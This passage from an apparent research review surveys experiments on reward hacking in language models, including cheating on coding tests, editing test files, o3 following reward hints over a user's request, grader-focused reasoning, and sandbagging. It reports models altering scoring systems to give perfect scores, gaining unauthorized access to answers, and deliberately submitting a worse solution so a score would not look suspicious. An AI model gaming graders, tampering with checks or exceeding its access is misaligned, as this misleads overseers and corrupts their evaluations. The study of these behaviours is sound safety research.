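Mixing in training on a written constitution reduced cheating on School of Reward Hacks, a different set of tasks, from 37% for both models to 26% and 24%. On ImpossibleBench, which is closer to what the models had practised, they cheated as much as before or more. We would expect this if training had produced both a practised way of cheating and a weaker general tendency to cheat, and the constitution affected only the general tendency.

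Other experiments looked for much broader changes. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* used openly available models to repeat an Anthropic study in which learning to cheat had led to other serious misbehaviour. The models consistently learned to cheat, but they showed serious misbehaviour on only some of the tests. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* trained two larger models, Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b, on many coding tasks on which they could cheat. Both learned to cheat without becoming egregiously misaligned.

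In the repeat of Anthropic's study, some models cheated while their written reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem. This happened when training penalised them for drifting too far from the original model. A reader then deleted one model's reasoning, and it still cheated in 20 of 20 attempts. That is good evidence of a practised trick, at least in that model, because it didn't need to plan in writing first.

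### Changing what a model believes its grader wants

Højmark and colleagues used their fake-document method to distinguish learning one way to cheat from learning to pursue whatever the grader rewards. They tested versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained on coding tasks until the models edited the files containing their tests. Højmark and colleagues then gave the models documents about an unrelated, harmless choice between two ways of building a list in Python.

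The grader preferred one way of writing programs, compact or long, and another authority (the model's users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law) preferred the other. A model that writes 90% of its programs the compact way when the grader prefers it, and 10% when the other authority does, has a gap of 80 points in the grader's favour.

Averaged over the three authorities, the gap rose from 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 for the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned editing tests, and a model that had learned only to edit tests would have no reason to respond to its grader's preferences about lists. The increase therefore suggests that training had made the models, especially gpt-oss, more responsive to their grader's preferences.

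To check the method, the researchers built one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right target for each model on short Python tasks, but on three other kinds of task it showed the model built to please users slightly favouring the grader. The researchers suspect that this model's training hadn't worked well. A gap in the grader's favour is therefore less informative than a change in the gap after training.

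The experiment still doesn't show whether the models optimize for the grader's approval or for the reward number itself. Either goal would lead a model to adopt the grader's style. The two goals would lead to different behavior if a model could overwrite the number without the grader seeing its work, but these models couldn't.

### The user's request or the reward

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a choice much like Turner's question about pizza. A user asks the model for an even number, while a note elsewhere in the prompt indicates that odd numbers will earn reward. The model has to choose between doing what the user asks and getting the reward. Both answers are easy to give, so the difficulty of the task can't be why a model cheats.

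The researchers gave this choice to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run without safety training. The late version chose odd numbers more often than the early one. The rate also rose over training when the note said "score" or "grade" instead of "reward", but not when it said "cost" or "loss". This suggests the model wasn't simply obeying whatever the note contained, because its choices depended on whether the number was good to have.

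When the researchers wrote the hint in a programming language known for being almost unreadable, the late version worked out the meaning step by step and followed the hint. It sometimes still did so after they told it that following the hint would be misaligned and that they didn't want it to. It also still sometimes followed the hint when they said that a person would review its reasoning if it disobeyed the user, and in one case it decided that this was probably a bluff.

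By Turner's definition, a reward optimizer must reliably choose reward without the task, and the model did so only sometimes. The note also delivered no reward, because the researchers weren't training the model at the time. At most, the model was acting on a belief about reward, like someone who presses a lever because a sign says it gives out cocaine.

Another possible target is whatever the model thinks the test is really about. One of the researchers wrote in the comments that the model often reasoned that the developers wanted it to take the hint. Højmark and colleagues found that this kind of reasoning makes such tests unstable. Across five tests that put the grader's preference in the prompt or the workspace, an early version of o3 came out as more reward-seeking on two, a late version did on another two, and they tied on the fifth. In a related test, GPT-5.5 favoured the grader over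 two rival authorities by 19 and 40 points. After the researchers added one line hinting at a hidden task, it leaned against the grader by 9 and 5 points.

Commenters also disagreed about whether the model pursued reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding retraining. One argued that a model with a secret plan would be foolish to give itself away for a trivial reward. The researcher replied that it had little to lose, because developers rarely retrain a model heavily for such behaviour. Neither could point to an experiment that would settle the question.

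The released version of o3, which had been through safety training, followed the hint less often. It may have come to pursue reward less or become better at recognizing tests. The researcher thinks recognizing tests is at least part of the reason.

### What models think about when someone is grading them

OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) reports that o3 reasoned about graders more often as training went on, even though successful cheating stayed very rare throughout. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because in a scenario that tempted the model to falsify safety logs, such thoughts became steadily more frequent while its reasoning stayed about the same length. Fixing tests that reward cheating may therefore not be enough to prevent an interest in graders.

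Turner's account of credit assignment would predict this if guessing what a grader will check also helps on honest tasks. Some of the reasoning sounds like plain reward-seeking. In one scenario, the model tried to work out which answers would "maximize final reward" and wrote that "we only care about grade for this conversation."

What a model writes about reward is a poor guide to its behaviour, however. In that scenario, which concerned a survey about seeking power, the model reasoned more and more about reward during training, but it misbehaved about as often at the end as at the start. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that the early and late versions of o3 discussed the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and acted to satisfy it in 39–42%, so they sometimes acted to satisfy the grader without discussing it.

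The effects of safety training varied widely by scenario. In the log scenario, reasoning about graders and oversight fell from 54.9% of attempts to 2.7%, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In an impossible coding task, such reasoning fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. OpenAI doesn't yet know whether the model in the log scenario learned to behave well for good reasons or merely stopped writing this reasoning down.

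Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, looks for thoughts that the model doesn't write down. The researchers used a tool that translates the model's internal activity into short descriptions. Because the descriptions are sometimes false, they checked them against a simpler measure. They distinguished between registering that a grader exists and considering how to exploit it. According to Digital Applied's (2026) summary of the card, about 24% of training episodes in the riskiest coding environments showed hidden awareness of grading, and 6% showed the model considering how to exploit the grader. Both became more common during training.

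When the researchers suppressed this awareness, which lowered the model's reward, they mainly noticed changes in how it presented its work. It less often flagged minor decisions as judgement calls, advertised its own good conduct, or declared that it had followed the user's instructions. The content of its programs seemed largely unaffected. The target here looks like a grader's approval, because these habits please a grader that reads the model's report but don't help a program pass its tests. The awareness was much less common when people at Anthropic used the model for real work, so the focus on graders may depend on how closely a situation resembles training.

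A few cases look more like tampering with the score itself. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, lists two in which the model altered a scoring system so that it always gave perfect scores. Højmark and colleagues describe another case, in which the model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers and then deliberately handed in a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A model that cared only about its score on that task wouldn't do this unless it expected a suspicious score not to count.

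### Escalation, persistence and neglect

Nothing in these experiments resembles the growing pull of a drug in Redish's model. The models in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* moved from mild gaming to editing their reward, but the researchers had arranged the tasks in that order. Africa and Ting's models raised their own grades to 1, the top of the scale. Their training method compared each reward with a running average of recent ones, so once nearly every grade was a 1, another 1 taught the models almost nothing.

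Wu and Tang provide better evidence of persistence. They tested their models on new problems of the same kind, without access to the tests. Models that had learned to cheat solved only 1.2% and 1.9% of these problems, compared with 15.2% and 6.8% for models that had never been able to cheat. The cheating models may have kept writing fake tests that no longer counted, as someone with a habit might, or they may have lost the skill to solve the problems.

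Results on a different set of programming problems suggest that the models hadn't forgotten how to program. Phi solved 57.3% of them after learning to cheat, compared with 68.2% for the version that never could cheat, and Llama solved 43.2%, compared with 48.7%. The drop was much larger on the familiar problems, which would make sense if those problems triggered the cheating. But the familiar problems were also harder, so a modest loss of skill could have lowered scores more there.

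A model can also cheat without getting anything for it. *Tmax* (2026) reports two clear cases in TMAX-9B, a model trained by reinforcement learning to work in a command line. In one, it was supposed to break a cipher but instead read the key from the program's memory. The model noted that this was cheating and that it needed to fix it, but submitted the solution anyway because the rules didn't forbid it. In the other, it couldn't process some documents, so it wrote the expected results by hand because it thought the evaluation probably checked only the final state.

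Both attempts scored zero. The model's conflict in the cipher case resembles that of a person who lights a cigarette while saying they should quit. But the model had no way to learn that cheating would fail, so this isn't the kind of persistence that matters for addiction, in which a person keeps using a drug after it has repeatedly harmed them.

The clearest case of neglect comes from agents much simpler than language models. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) gave agents an internal signal of how well their needs were met, which they could refill themselves, and capped the reward they could get from it. The agents learned with PPO, the other method Turner names. In both tasks tested, they ended up relieving their needs without solving the task, and they did worse at it than agents without the signal.

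Limiting the reward from tampering was therefore not enough to prevent it. Solving the task was the best policy at every setting the researchers checked, so the agents lost reward by neglecting it. An agent that was maximizing reward, and understood how to get it, would have solved the task. These agents instead learned to seek relief that was easy to find. In that respect, they are more like someone who drinks to feel better tonight than someone who maximizes lifetime pleasure.

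When refilling the signal carried a modest penalty, the agents went back to solving the task, much as some of the Geneva mice stopped stimulating their dopamine neurons when doing so also brought a shock.
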